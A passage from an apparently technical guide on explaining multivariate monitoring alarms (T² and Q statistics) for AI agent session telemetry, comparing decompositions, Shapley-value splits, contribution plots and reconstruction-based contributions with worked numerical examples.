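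The session at (1, 4, 1) has a value of 4 for tokens and 1 for both calls and duration. When its T² is split in the order tokens, calls, duration, the share for tokens is 4² = 16.0. The regression on tokens predicts 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 for calls, with a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The actual value is 1, so the share for calls is (1 − 3.2)² / 0.36 = 13.4. Tokens and calls together predict 2.2 for duration, with a variance of 0.29, and the share for duration is the remaining 5.2. In the order calls, duration, tokens, the shares are 1.0 for calls, 0.1 for duration and 33.5 for tokens.

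The tool-call term is 13.4, even though the number of calls was ordinary, because the regression predicts that number from the token count. A healthy session with a token count four standard deviations above the mean would have been very large and would have made many more calls, so the ordinary number is 3.7 standard deviations too low. The term is named after the tool calls, but the fault is in the token count used to predict them. When the token count comes last, two healthy variables predict it, and its own term contains the whole discrepancy. A large conditional term therefore identifies the faulty variable only if the variables that predict it are healthy, which the investigator does not yet know.

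### Choosing among the orders

Three variables can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways, and p variables in p! ways. Many orders share terms, because a conditional term depends on which variables came before but not on their order. Each variable can be conditioned on any subset of the other p − 1, so it has 2^(p−1) possible terms, and there are p·2^(p−1) distinct terms across all orders. The table gives all twelve terms for the session at (1, 4, 1).

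| Variable | Alone | Given calls | Given tokens | Given duration | Given both others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1.0 | – | 13.4 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| Tokens | 16.0 | 28.4 | – | 28.4 | 33.5 |
| Duration | 1.0 | 0.1 | 13.4 | – | 5.2 |

Each term has its own limit. If the baseline is known, a term follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom in healthy sessions, and the 1% limit is 6.6. If the operator estimated the baseline from m sessions, Lee gives the limit for a term with k predicting variables as

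$$\text{limit}=\frac{(m+1)(m-1)}{m\,(m-k-1)}\;F_{\alpha;\,1,\,m-k-1}$$

With thirty baseline sessions, the limit rises from 7.9 for an unconditional term to 9.3 for a term with four predictors. A large unconditional term means that the variable is extreme on its own, while a large conditional term means that it departs from its usual relation to the predictors. In the table, six of the twelve terms exceed 6.6, and two of those six belong to calls and duration.

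A term that exceeds its limit is weaker evidence than it appears. An investigator who checks twelve terms at 1% each has several chances of a false positive, and with ten variables there are 5,120 terms. Lee also objects that investigators look at the terms only after T² has crossed its limit. In those sessions, terms exceed their limits much more than 1% of the time, even when the alarm is false, because something had to be large to set off the alarm.

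Computing every term is also impractical when there are many variables. *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals* (Mason, Tracy and Young, 1997) recommends a sequential search that usually stops early. As Lee describes it, the investigator first computes the p unconditional terms, removes every variable whose term crosses its limit, and recalculates T² on the rest. If the new T² no longer signals, the removed variables explain the alarm. Otherwise, the investigator computes the terms with one predictor among the remaining variables, removes each pair with a significant term, and checks T² again. If it still signals, the investigator moves on to terms with two predictors, and so on.

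At (1, 4, 1), the search removes tokens immediately. The T² of calls and duration is then 1.1, far below the two-variable limit of 9.2, so the search ends with the right answer. At (1, −1, 1), every unconditional term is 1.0, so the search moves on to pairs. The pair of calls and tokens gives 9.0, as does the pair of tokens and duration, while calls and duration give 0.1. The search reports two broken relations, and the investigator has to notice that both involve tokens.

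Starting with the unconditional terms keeps an extreme token count from making calls appear to be at fault. But it also assumes that a variable that is extreme on its own is the one at fault. Lee points out that the search discards such variables without examining their relations to the others.

Lee also describes an older procedure, published by Murphy in 1987, which works like forward selection in regression. It picks the variable with the largest unconditional term and tests the remainder of T². If the remainder is significant, it finds the best pair, then adds a third variable, and so on. At (1, 4, 1) the remainder after tokens is 18.6, above the limit of 9.2, so the procedure continues. Adding either calls or duration reduces the remainder to 5.2, below the limit for one variable. The procedure therefore selects tokens and one of the two healthy variables, and the choice between those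 two is arbitrary because they are tied.

The two procedures also disagreed in Lee's worked example, which has five measurements of water quality, a baseline of thirty observations and one observation with a T² of 26.1. No unconditional term was significant. The sequential search then found that the relation between acidity and phosphate departed from the baseline, removed both variables, and stopped after computing 25 terms instead of all 80. Murphy's procedure identified four of the five variables.

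Lee then simulated three equally correlated variables, shifted the mean of the first, and counted how often each approach identified that variable. At a correlation of 0.8 and a shift of three standard deviations, testing all four of the shifted variable's terms identified it in 99.8% of cases. Testing only its unconditional term identified it in 85.7%, and Murphy's procedure in 0.8%. At a correlation of 0.2, the rates, in the same order, were 73.9%, 72.8% and 64.9%.

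The comparison favors the full set of terms. The unconditional term is one of the four, so testing all four can never do worse, and Lee did not count how often the terms of the two unshifted variables also crossed their limits. Murphy's 0.8% is low partly because Lee counted a success only if little of T² remained after subtracting the shifted variable's own term. For a session at (3, 0, 0), T² is 31.2 and that term is 9, so 22.2 remains even though the procedure picks the right variable first. The simulation does show that when variables are strongly correlated, an unconditional term is a poor measure of how much a variable adds to T².

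### Removing one variable

An investigator can avoid choosing an order by calculating, for each variable, how far T² would fall without it. In *Contributors to a Multivariate Statistical Process Control Chart Signal*, Runger, Alt and Montgomery (1996) proposed this difference as a measure of each variable's contribution. By the derivation above, the difference equals the term that the variable receives when it comes last, which is why Bersimis and colleagues class the method as a special case of the Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition. The differences for (1, 4, 1) are therefore the final column of the table: 5.2 for calls, 33.5 for tokens and 5.2 for duration.

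Software can calculate all p falls without removing anything. Write ω for the entries of the inverse covariance matrix **Σ**⁻¹, and multiply that matrix by the session's deviations to get a column **g**:

$$\mathbf{g}=\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),\qquad T^2-T^2_{\text{without }j}=\frac{g_j^2}{\omega_{jj}}$$

For (1, 4, 1), **g** is (−4.23, 10.77, −4.23). Dividing each entry by 3.462 gives the difference between that variable and its value predicted from all the others. Calls and duration are 1.2 below their predicted values, and tokens are 3.1 above. The signs are worth keeping because they show the direction of each difference, which squaring hides.

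The falls do not have to add up to T². Here they add up to 43.8, and in Lee's water example to 54.1, more than twice the T² of 26.1. In that example, four of the five falls exceed the limit of 9.3, although the sequential search needed to remove only two variables. The sum can also be far smaller than T². Two features with a correlation of 0.99, each three standard deviations high, have a T² of 9.0, but removing either one lowers it by only 0.05 because the other carries nearly the same information. A chart of the falls would barely show a departure that affects both features equally.

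### The Shapley value

If an investigator wants contributions that add up but don't depend on an order, the obvious move is to average over all of them. Lloyd Shapley proposed this in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and have to divide the proceeds. Here the players are the variables. A function v assigns a value to every subset S of variables, starting at zero for the empty set, and the Shapley value of variable j is

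$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

P is the set of all variables, and |S| is the number of variables in S. The difference in brackets is what j adds when the variables in S are already included. The fraction in front is the share of the p! orders in which exactly the variables in S come before j. With three variables, j comes first in a third of the orders, second in a third, and last in a third.

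The Shapley value is the only division that has all three properties listed in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022). The contributions add up to the value of the full set. Two variables that add the same amount to every subset receive the same share. If a variable adds at least as much to every subset in one game as in another, its share in the first game is at least as large. These properties determine the shares only after someone has chosen v. For T², choosing v means deciding what the statistic would be if some variables were absent, and there are two common choices.

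### Absent variables at their means

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser set each absent variable to its baseline mean and calculate T² as usual. In general, a Shapley value takes 2^p evaluations, but they prove that this version has a simple closed form:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-\mu_j)\sum_{k=1}^{p}\omega_{jk}\,(x_k-\mu_k)=(x_j-\mu_j)\,g_j$$

The proof counts subsets, but the result also follows from adding the variables one at a time in random order. When variable j is added, T² changes by j's square term plus its products with the variables already present. Each other variable comes before j half the time. On average, j therefore receives its whole square term and half of each of its products, and the other variable in each product receives the other half.

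For (1, 4, 1), the contribution from calls is their squared term minus half of each cross term they share with another variable, or 3.5 − 12.3/2 − 3.1/2 = −4.2. Duration also contributes −4.2, and tokens contribute 43.1. Allowing for rounding, the three contributions add up to the T-squared value of 34.6.

The calculation also works on larger structures, because it only rearranges the T² formula. *Robust Covariance Estimation and Explainable Outlier Detection for Matrix-Valued Data* (Mayrhofer, Radojičić and Filzmoser, 2024) extends it to observations that are tables, and divides the distance among rows, columns or individual cells. An agent's run could be such a table, with a row for each step and a column for each measurement, and the contributions would then show which steps contributed most to the alarm. The runs would need to have the same number of steps or be aligned in some way, because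 the method compares each cell with that cell's mean across runs.

### Absent variables at their conditional expectations

The alternative is to set each absent variable to the value predicted from the present ones. If only tokens are present, at 4, then calls and duration are each set to 3.2 instead of 0. A variable that equals its predicted value adds a conditional term of zero, so T² for the completed session equals T² for the present variables alone. Adding another variable therefore increases T² by that variable's conditional term given those already present. Each variable's Shapley value is then the average of its Mason-Young-Tracy terms over all orders of adding the variables.

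Across the six orders, tokens get 16.0 twice, 28.4 twice and 33.5 twice, an average of 26.0. Calls get 1.0, 1.0, 0.1, 13.4, 5.2 and 5.2, an average of 4.3, and duration is the same.

| Variables present | T² with the others at their means | T² with the others at their conditional expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Calls or duration alone | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Tokens alone | 55.4 | 16.0 |
| Calls and duration | 3.8 | 1.1 |
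| Tokens and one other | 46.5 | 29.4 |
| All three | 34.6 | 34.6 |

In the left-hand column, adding calls to tokens lowers T² from 55.4 to 46.5. In the right-hand column, adding a variable never lowers T², because the change is always a square. Conditional contributions to T² are therefore never negative.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prefer means because conditional expectations require an assumption about the distribution and may take exponentially many calculations. The assumption matters less for T² than for other statistics, since the usual control limit already assumes normality, and under normality the conditional expectations are linear regressions that can be computed from the means and covariance matrix. The number of calculations can still be a problem. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, which is manageable for one alarm, but forty have about a trillion. With that many,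 averaging over a few thousand random orders of the variables is a practical substitute, although the contributions will differ slightly from one calculation to the next.

General-purpose software may also give slightly different numbers because many programs average T² over values drawn from healthy data instead of inserting a single mean or expectation. T² for the empty set is then p, the average for healthy sessions, rather than zero, so the contributions add up to T² minus p. With normal data and a known baseline, every contribution is exactly 1 lower in either version, so tokens would receive 42.1 or 25.0.

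### Negative contributions and a comparison

A variable's contribution is negative when its deviation from its mean and its deviation from the value the other variables predict have opposite signs. The closed form multiplies the first deviation by **g**, which has the same sign as the second. At (1, 4, 1), for example, calls are above their mean but below the 2.2 that tokens and duration predict. Moving calls down to their mean would widen that gap and raise T², so their contribution is negative. A negative contribution is easy to misread as a sign of a calculation error or an unusually low value.

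This also means that a single variable can contribute more than 100% of T². Tokens contribute 124% here, so a pie chart cannot show the split. If a program discards negative contributions or plots their absolute values, the contributions it shows no longer add up to T².

| Method | Calls | Tokens | Duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional terms | 1.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 |
| Order tokens, calls, duration | 13.4 | 16.0 | 5.2 | 34.6 |
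| Order calls, duration, tokens | 1.0 | 33.5 | 0.1 | 34.6 |
| Fall in T² when the variable is removed | 5.2 | 33.5 | 5.2 | 43.8 |
| Shapley value, absent variables at means | −4.2 | 43.1 | −4.2 | 34.6 |
| Shapley value, absent variables at conditional expectations | 4.3 | 26.0 | 4.3 | 34.6 |

Depending on the method, the contribution of tokens ranges from 16 to 43 and that of calls from −4 to 13, even though every figure is calculated correctly from the same session and baseline. Minitab's *Using decomposed T2 values to investigate your process* describes the printed values only as each variable's contribution to an out-of-control point. Comparing contributions from two programs requires knowing which method each one uses.

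All six rows put tokens first, but this agreement is partly luck, because tokens are extreme both on their own and given the other variables. A session at (3, 0, 3) also has a T² of 34.6, but it made many calls and ran for a long time with an exactly average token count. Suppose the session really was large and the recording software lost part of the token count. Setting absent variables to their means gives 0 to tokens and 17.3 each to calls and duration. Removing tokens lowers T² by 24.6, while removing either of the others lowers it by 9.6. Using conditional expectations gives 13.5 to tokens and 10.5 to each of the others.

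The closed form assigns zero contribution to a variable that sits at its mean, however unusual that value is given the other variables, because it multiplies by the variable's deviation. The usual sequential search also misses such a variable. It removes calls and duration, whose unconditional terms are both 9, and does not flag tokens. This matters for agents because a component or counter that stops working can easily leave an ordinary value in a session where everything else is high.

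### A mistaken equality

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser give a further reason for using means, but it holds only when the present variables are uncorrelated with the absent ones. In their 2022 preprint, they state that T² with the absent variables at their means equals the T² of the present variables alone, computed from those variables' own covariances. This equality would make the two versions of the Shapley value the same. For tokens alone, however, the first T² is 55.4 and the second is 16.

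*Robustness and Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate, Matrix-variate, and Functional Settings* (Mayrhofer, 2024) reproduces the article as published in 2023, where the remark now uses the relevant part of the inverse covariance matrix instead of inverting the relevant part of the covariance matrix. The equation now holds (3.462 × 16 = 55.4), but the text still concludes that analysing the mean-substituted session is equivalent to analysing the smaller set of variables, which does not follow.

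The 3.462 in the corrected equation is the inverse of 0.289, the variance of tokens when both calls and duration are known. So 55.4 is the squared distance of the token count from its mean, divided by that variance, in a session known to have exactly average calls and duration. Setting a variable to its mean keeps it in the calculation and treats it as known to be average, which makes a token value of 4 far more surprising than it would be if nothing were known about the rest of the session. The closed form and its proof don't depend on the remark, so the contributions are unaffected.

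### Changing the reference point

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser recognize that the mean is not always the right comparison, and they propose two algorithms that use their measure of each variable's contribution to find faulty values. One repeatedly moves the variable with the largest contribution towards its mean until T² falls below the limit. The other first replaces the mean with a reference point, which contains the value of each variable that would best fit the variables not under suspicion. It updates this point as more variables come under suspicion.

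Mayrhofer and Filzmoser test both algorithms on an observation of five variables, (0, 1, 2, 2.2, 2.5), whose means are 0 and whose correlations are all 0.9. T² is 44.9. Measured from the mean, the contributions are 0, −5.1, 9.9, 15.3 and 24.8, and the first algorithm changes the last three variables. The second algorithm flags the first two, because it treats the three high values as a sign that the true level is about 2, which makes 0 and 1 too low. They say the results differ because the first algorithm describes how the observation differs from the whole data set, while the second describes how its parts differ from each other. An investigator looking for the faulty counter can't tell from the five values alone which result is right.

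Mayrhofer and Filzmoser compared the two algorithms on simulated data with planted errors. In one set-up, the errors broke the correlations without making single values extreme. When the data had a mixture of strong and weak correlations, 92% of the values that the second algorithm flagged were truly faulty, compared with 55% for the algorithm that works from the mean. Both found about 55% of the faulty values. The algorithm that works from the mean did better when correlations were low and the errors shifted several variables upwards together, scoring 0.57 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, against 0.48 for the second algorithm. Agent totals are strongly correlated, which favours a reference point that takes the healthy variables into account.

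Both algorithms also correctly identified an obvious error in real data on 245 cars from the BBC programme *Top Gear*. For one car, the largest contribution came from its acceleration time, which was listed as zero. Such errors are easy to identify because the value is impossible on its own.

### True to the model or true to the data

Anyone who uses Shapley values to explain a machine-learning model must choose between means and conditional expectations, and researchers have debated this choice at length. Chen and colleagues named the two positions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). An explanation is true to the model if it describes only how the model uses its inputs. This requires filling in absent inputs without regard to the present ones, as one does when inserting means. An explanation is true to the data if it respects the relations between the inputs, which requires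 conditional expectations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the purpose. A person refused a loan needs to know what the model responds to, whereas a biologist studying genes cares more about the genes than about one particular model.

*Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) argues for the first position on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes the inputs in the outside world, so removing an input should mean setting it independently of the others. Conditional expectations don't do this, and as a result they give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use.

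Suppose that the monitor in the running example still records calls and tokens, but its alarm statistic is just the squared token value, 16. When only calls are present, with a value of 1, the conditional expectation of tokens is 0.8, and the statistic rises from 0 to 0.64. Calls therefore receive a contribution of 0.3, even though the statistic doesn't use them. Someone auditing the monitor would call that an error, but someone investigating the session might reply that a raised number of calls is a reason to expect more tokens.

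The usual reply to Janzing and colleagues is that independent replacement creates combinations of inputs that never occur. Frye and colleagues, in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020), object that a model's output for such combinations may be meaningless because its training didn't constrain it there. Kumar and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), find serious faults with both positions and doubt that Shapley values are suitable for measuring feature importance at all. Conditional versions are still used. For example, Olsen, in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations* (2023), uses them to explain predictions from tabular data.

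The objection about impossible inputs is weaker for T² than for a neural network, because T² is a known formula that gives the right distance everywhere, including for a session with tokens at 4 and everything else at 0. Such a session would be even rarer than the one that raised the alarm, and its T² of 55.4 correctly reflects that. Janzing and colleagues' objection is also much weaker here, because T² normally uses every variable in the monitor.

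Inserting means shows how the alarm would have changed if a counter had shown its average value, while using conditional expectations shows what a monitor without that counter would have reported. Both divisions are faithful to the statistic, but an investigator usually wants to know what the counter would have shown without the fault, and neither division shows that. A division that is "true to the data" is therefore not necessarily faithful to the departure. At (1, 4, 1), for example, the conditional version assigns 4.3 to calls, although nothing had happened to them.

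The answers to the two questions differ most for near-duplicate features. The pair with a correlation of 0.99, for example, had a T² of 12.6 both at (0.5, 0) and at (0, −0.5). Inserting means assigns the whole 12.6 to the first feature in one session and to the second in the other, although the gap between the features is the same. Conditional expectations split it almost evenly, 6.4 to 6.2, which is less satisfying in an incident report but closer to what can be determined from the monitor.

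## Splitting a Q alarm and reconstructing a suspect variable

The Q statistic is a sum of squared residuals, one for each variable, so splitting it seems not to require a rule for dividing the products of pairs of variables, as splitting T² does. But each residual depends on every variable in the session, and the largest sometimes belongs to a variable that behaved normally.

### The contribution plot

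Miller, Swanson and Heckler (1998), in *Contribution plots*, call the difficulty of tracing an alarm to its source the "missing link" in multivariate quality control. Their remedy is a chart with one bar for each variable. For Q, the usual height of the bar is the squared residual:

$$\text{contribution}_j=e_j^2,\qquad e_j=x_j-\hat{x}_j$$

At (1, 4, 1), the one-component model leaves residuals of −1, 2 and −1. Squaring them gives contributions of 1 for calls, 4 for tokens and 1 for duration, which add up to the Q of 6, against a limit of 1.84. The longest bar is for tokens, which is the right variable. Some software plots the residuals without squaring them. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* defines contributions to Q this way, so the bars here would be −1, 2 and −1. These show that tokens are higher than the model predicts and the other two variables are lower, but they don't add up to Q.

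An investigator can make the same kind of chart for T² on the retained components. One common formula divides each score by the standard deviation of its component, converts the scaled scores back into one value per variable, and squares those values. At (1, 4, 1), each of the three contributions is about 1.5, and they add up to 4.6, which is below the limit of 6.6, so T² raised no alarm. Even if T² had raised an alarm, the chart wouldn't have identified a variable, because with one equally weighted component T² depends only on the sum of the three variables. The points (1, 4, 1), (2, 2, 2) and (6, 0, 0) therefore all give the same three bars.

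Another formula multiplies each variable's own value by the amount that the scaled scores assign to it. *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000) extends it to models whose components are correlated. At (1, 4, 1), the formula gives 0.8, 3.1 and 0.8, which appears to single out tokens. At (2, 2, 2), where T² is the same, it gives 1.5 for each variable. The component's score is identical in the two sessions, so the difference comes entirely from multiplying by the variable's own value. Like the closed-form Shapley value for the full T², this formula can give negative contributions.

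### How one departure spreads over the residuals

The weights that define a component are its loadings. Let **P** be the matrix whose columns hold the loadings of the retained components, and measure every variable from its mean. The residuals are then

$$\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{x},\qquad \mathbf{R}=\mathbf{I}-\mathbf{P}\mathbf{P}^{\top}$$

The residual projection matrix **R** removes the part of a session that the model can reproduce. In the running example, the three loadings are equal, so **R** has 2/3 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere.

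The session began at (1, 1, 1), which the model reproduces exactly. Adding three standard deviations of tokens adds three times the token column of **R** to the residuals, which gives −1, 2 and −1. The extra tokens therefore caused all three residuals, including those for calls and duration. This spread from a faulty variable to healthy ones is called smearing. It happens because the model compresses the session into a single score, which the extra tokens raise, and then uses that score to rebuild the session with more calls and a longer duration than it had.

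The diagonal of **R** shows how much of Q remains with the faulty variable. Applying **R** twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the model can't reproduce any part of the residuals. It follows that the squared entries in column j add up to the diagonal entry:

$$\sum_i r_{ij}^2=r_{jj}=1-\sum_{a=1}^{k}p_{ja}^2$$

Here p with its subscripts is the loading of variable j on component a. If the model would have reproduced the session perfectly without the fault, the faulty variable's share of Q is r_jj. For tokens, that share is two thirds, or 4 out of 6. When this diagonal entry is above one half, the faulty variable must have the longest bar, because less than half of Q is left for the others.

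The diagonal entries add up to the number of discarded components, so with p variables and k retained components, their average is (p − k)/p. In a monitor with twenty features and fifteen retained components, a faulty variable therefore accounts for only a quarter of Q on average. Variables that the model reproduces closely account for even less.

Westerhuis and colleagues demonstrated smearing with two temperatures and a pressure from an industrial batch process. They fitted a two-component model to 45 normal batches and constructed a new batch that followed the average exactly until halfway through, when one temperature and the pressure jumped. The other temperature kept following the average but still had large residuals, and all three variables had residuals before the jump. The early residuals arose because the model treated the whole batch as one long observation. When the researchers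 recalculated the residuals as if each measurement had just arrived, the early ones disappeared, but the temperature that had not jumped still had large residuals after the jump.

The same could happen in a monitor that treats all the steps of an agent's run as one observation. An error at step 30 could produce a residual at step 5. Calculating the residuals step by step would show more reliably where the fault began, but it would not reliably identify the variables involved.

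### A chart that points to the wrong variable

In the running example, smearing reduces the contribution from tokens without changing its rank. With different loadings, smearing can change the rank too. Suppose an operator fits a one-component model to three features without first rescaling them to equal variance. The first feature varies most, so it dominates the component, and the loadings are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.173. In the next session, the first feature is 10 units above its mean and the other two are at their means.

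The score is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The model multiplies this score by the loadings to reconstruct the session as (8.1, 3.6, 1.6). The reconstruction reproduces most of the first feature's value of 10 and raises the other two features in proportion to their loadings.

| Feature | Actual value | Rebuilt value | Residual | Contribution to Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Second | 0 | 3.6 | −3.6 | 13.0 |
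| Third | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 2.4 |

The second feature accounts for more than two thirds of Q, although the fault didn't change it. A larger fault wouldn't correct the ranking, because a shift of 100 units instead of 10 would make every contribution a hundred times larger and leave their order the same.

*Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) identifies this as one of two defects in contribution plots. The other is that contributions are uneven even when nothing is wrong. In this example, the diagonal entries of **R** are 0.19, 0.84 and 0.97. If healthy sessions vary equally in the two discarded directions, the features' average contributions are proportional to these entries. The first feature normally contributes much less than the second, so a contribution of 3.6 from the first is more unusual than 13.0 from the second.

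Westerhuis and colleagues address the unevenness by giving each contribution its own control limit, calculated from the residuals of normal batches. An investigator then looks for contributions that are unusually large for their variable. If variation is equal across the discarded directions, this ranks the first feature above the second, because 3.6/0.19 is 19.0 and 13.0/0.84 is 15.4.

### Replacing one value at a time

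Alcala and Qin obtain a similar correction by asking how far the alarm would fall if one variable had a different value. Subtract an amount f from variable j and leave the others alone. Q becomes

$$Q(f)=Q-2f\,e_j+f^2\,r_{jj}$$

This is a parabola in f, with its minimum at

$$f_j=\frac{e_j}{r_{jj}}$$

The reconstruction-based contribution (RBC) is the difference between the original Q and this minimum:

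$$\text{RBC}_j=Q-Q(f_j)=\frac{e_j^2}{r_{jj}}$$

For Q, the RBC is therefore the ordinary contribution divided by the variable's diagonal entry in **R**. These entries differ between variables, so the division can change how the variables rank.

At (1, 4, 1), the best replacement for the token count is 1, which brings Q from 6 to zero, so the RBC for tokens is 6. The best replacement for calls is 2.5, halfway between the other two variables. This lowers Q only to 4.5, so the RBC for calls is 1.5. The RBC for duration is also 1.5. The calculation also estimates the size and direction of the fault. Here it estimates that the token count is three standard deviations too high, which is exactly right.

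In the example with unequal loadings, the RBCs are 19.0, 15.4 and 2.5. The first feature now ranks first, because returning it to its mean removes the alarm completely. Replacing the second feature with its best value, about 4.3, still leaves a Q of 3.6.

RBCs don't have to add up to the statistic. Their sum is 9 in the running example, where Q is 6, and 36.9 in the other example, where Q is 19. Each RBC is best read as the result of a separate repair that leaves the other variables unchanged.

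The same method works for T², using the matrix that defines T² in place of **R**. If the monitor keeps every component, replacing a variable with the value that minimizes T² has the same effect as removing it, so the RBCs at (1, 4, 1) are again 5.2, 33.5 and 5.2. If the monitor keeps only the first component, all three RBCs are 4.6, because changing any one variable can bring the total back to zero.

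### Why a large single fault always ranks first

Alcala and Qin prove that the RBC gives the highest value to the faulty variable when one variable has departed and all the others are at their means. Let variable j be the faulty one, with a departure of size f. Every residual is then f times an entry from column j of **R**, and the RBCs are

$$\text{RBC}_j=r_{jj}\,f^2,\qquad \text{RBC}_i=\frac{r_{ij}^2}{r_{ii}}\,f^2$$

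Write **u**ᵢ for column i of **R**. Since **R** is symmetric and applying it twice changes nothing, each entry of **R** is the inner product of two of its columns. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the square of an inner product to the product of the squared lengths:

$$r_{ij}^2=(\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j)^2\le\lVert\mathbf{u}_i\rVert^2\,\lVert\mathbf{u}_j\rVert^2=r_{ii}\,r_{jj}$$

Dividing by r_ii and multiplying by f² shows that no other variable's RBC can exceed that of variable j. An ordinary contribution plot ranks the variables correctly only if r_ij² is no larger than r_jj², which no theorem guarantees. This condition fails in the example with unequal loadings, where r₁₂ is −0.36 and r₁₁ is 0.19.

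A shorter argument is that undoing the only fault brings Q to zero, and no other repair can lower it further. For Q, this holds whenever the model would have reproduced the session without the fault. The healthy variables must be in the right proportions, but they don't have to be at their means, so the method works at (1, 4, 1), where the session was slightly busy before the extra tokens.

The inequality also has a geometric meaning, because an RBC divided by Q is the squared cosine of the angle between the session's residuals and the residual pattern that a fault in that variable alone would produce. Ranking by RBC therefore finds the single-variable fault whose pattern fits the residuals best. This resembles older diagnosis methods that compare angles directly. Alcala and Qin report in *Unification of Contribution Analysis for Process Monitoring* that the angle-based and reconstruction-based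 methods are related and that both correctly diagnose a very large fault in one sensor.

### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee allows ties. If the monitor discards only one component, all residuals lie along one direction, and every single-variable fault produces the same pattern apart from its size and sign. The RBCs are then equal for all variables with a nonzero residual loading. Ordinary contributions are worse in this case because they can single out the wrong variable. Alcala and Qin show with three variables that the largest contribution always belongs to the variable with the largest residual loading, whichever variable is faulty.

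Near-duplicate telemetry often produces such ties. If the monitor keeps only the common component of the earlier two features, whose correlation is 0.99, it rebuilds the point (0.5, 0) as (0.25, 0.25). Q is then 0.125, nearly twice its 99% limit of 0.066. Both RBCs are also 0.125, because setting either feature equal to the other reduces Q to zero. The tie is correct, since the session's residuals can't distinguish between the two features.

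The denominator of an RBC can be zero, as Pan, Dong and Qin (2015) note in *Fault Diagnosis Using Concurrent Projection to Latent Structures*, and the RBC then doesn't exist. For Q, this happens when the retained components reproduce a variable completely. Changing that variable then has no effect on Q, so the method can't attribute a Q alarm to it.

Smearing also remains a problem with RBCs. Alcala and Qin derive a control limit for each RBC under normal conditions, and in the running example the 99% limit is 1.33. Calls and duration both have RBCs of 1.5, which exceed the limit even though neither variable departed. An RBC chart can therefore show more high bars than there are faults. For this reason, Alcala and Qin warn against using the limits to identify faulty variables and recommend relying on the ranking instead.

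Ordinary variation can change the ranking when the fault is moderate. For example, a healthy session at (0.4, 1, 1.6) has somewhat fewer calls and a somewhat longer duration than expected for its token count. Its Q is 0.72, and about one in six healthy sessions has a higher Q. Adding 1.5 standard deviations of tokens moves the session to (0.4, 2.5, 1.6), where Q is 2.22 and the monitor raises an alarm. The RBCs are 1.8 for calls, 1.5 for tokens and about 0.02 for duration. Calls rank first because their ordinary shortfall and the smearing from tokens happen to have the same sign.

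In *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*, Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2020) reduce errors of this kind by combining evidence over time. They monitor 18 sensors on a light aircraft, ten times a second. At each reading, the sensor with the highest contribution gains 0.01 points and every other sensor loses 0.005. The method declares a fault when a sensor reaches 0.2 points, which takes at least 20 readings. Cartocci and colleagues found this particularly effective at reducing false alarms. A monitor that scores every step of an agent's run could use a similar rule, though many runs have fewer than 20 steps. Accumulating evidence also removes only errors that vary from one reading to the next. If smearing gives the same healthy variable the highest contribution every time, the method will eventually declare that variable faulty.

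The guarantee fails when several variables are faulty at once, even without noise. If we again start from (1, 1, 1) but add three standard deviations to both calls and duration, the session moves to (4, 1, 4), with residuals of 1, −2 and 1. The RBCs are 1.5, 6 and 1.5, so tokens, the only healthy variable, ranks first. It also seems to account for the whole alarm, because raising it to 4 would restore normal proportions. An investigator who knows only the three totals could reasonably conclude that the recorder had lost some tokens from a large session. RBC is therefore faithful to the departure only if a single variable departed, which the data can't confirm.

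### How often the ranking is right

To test moderate faults, Alcala and Qin simulated six variables driven by three hidden factors, with a little independent noise in each variable. They fitted the component model to 1,000 normal observations and generated 2,000 faulty observations by choosing a variable at random and adding a shift drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. Q detected 78.4% of the faults, while T² on the retained components detected 25.7%.

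Alcala and Qin also tested a combined index, which is the sum of Q and T², each divided by its control limit. For the faults that Q detected, they counted how often the faulty variable had the largest contribution to each of the three statistics.

| Statistic used for diagnosis | Ordinary contributions, correct | RBC, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 78.3% | 90.9% |
| T² on retained components | 46.8% | 57.6% |
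| Combined index | 95.3% | 97.9% |

RBC did better in every row, but the choice of statistic mattered more. Ordinary contributions to the combined index were right more often than RBCs for Q alone. The running example suggests why. Increasing calls to 2.5 would improve the proportions of (1, 4, 1), but it would also make the session larger, which the combined index penalizes. The RBCs for the combined index are 0.5, 3.8 and 0.5, so the value for tokens is nearly eight times the value for calls, compared with four times for Q.

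Among the faults that T² detected, ordinary contributions to Q were right 60.7% of the time and the RBCs for Q 91.1%. This is probably because T² mostly detects faults in variables with large loadings on the retained components. Those variables have small diagonal entries in **R**, and most of their contribution smears onto other variables.

The advantage of RBC is less consistent elsewhere. Pan and colleagues compared it with ordinary contributions in a related model that links five process measurements to two quality measurements. When they shifted a quality measurement by 1 unit, Q detected only 7.8% of the faults. Ordinary contributions to Q were right in 38% of those detected cases, and RBCs in none. With a shift of 3, RBCs were right in 98.6% of cases and ordinary contributions in 66.4%. When they instead shifted a process measurement by 3, ordinary contributions to Q did slightly better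 than RBCs, at 79.2% against 73.6%.

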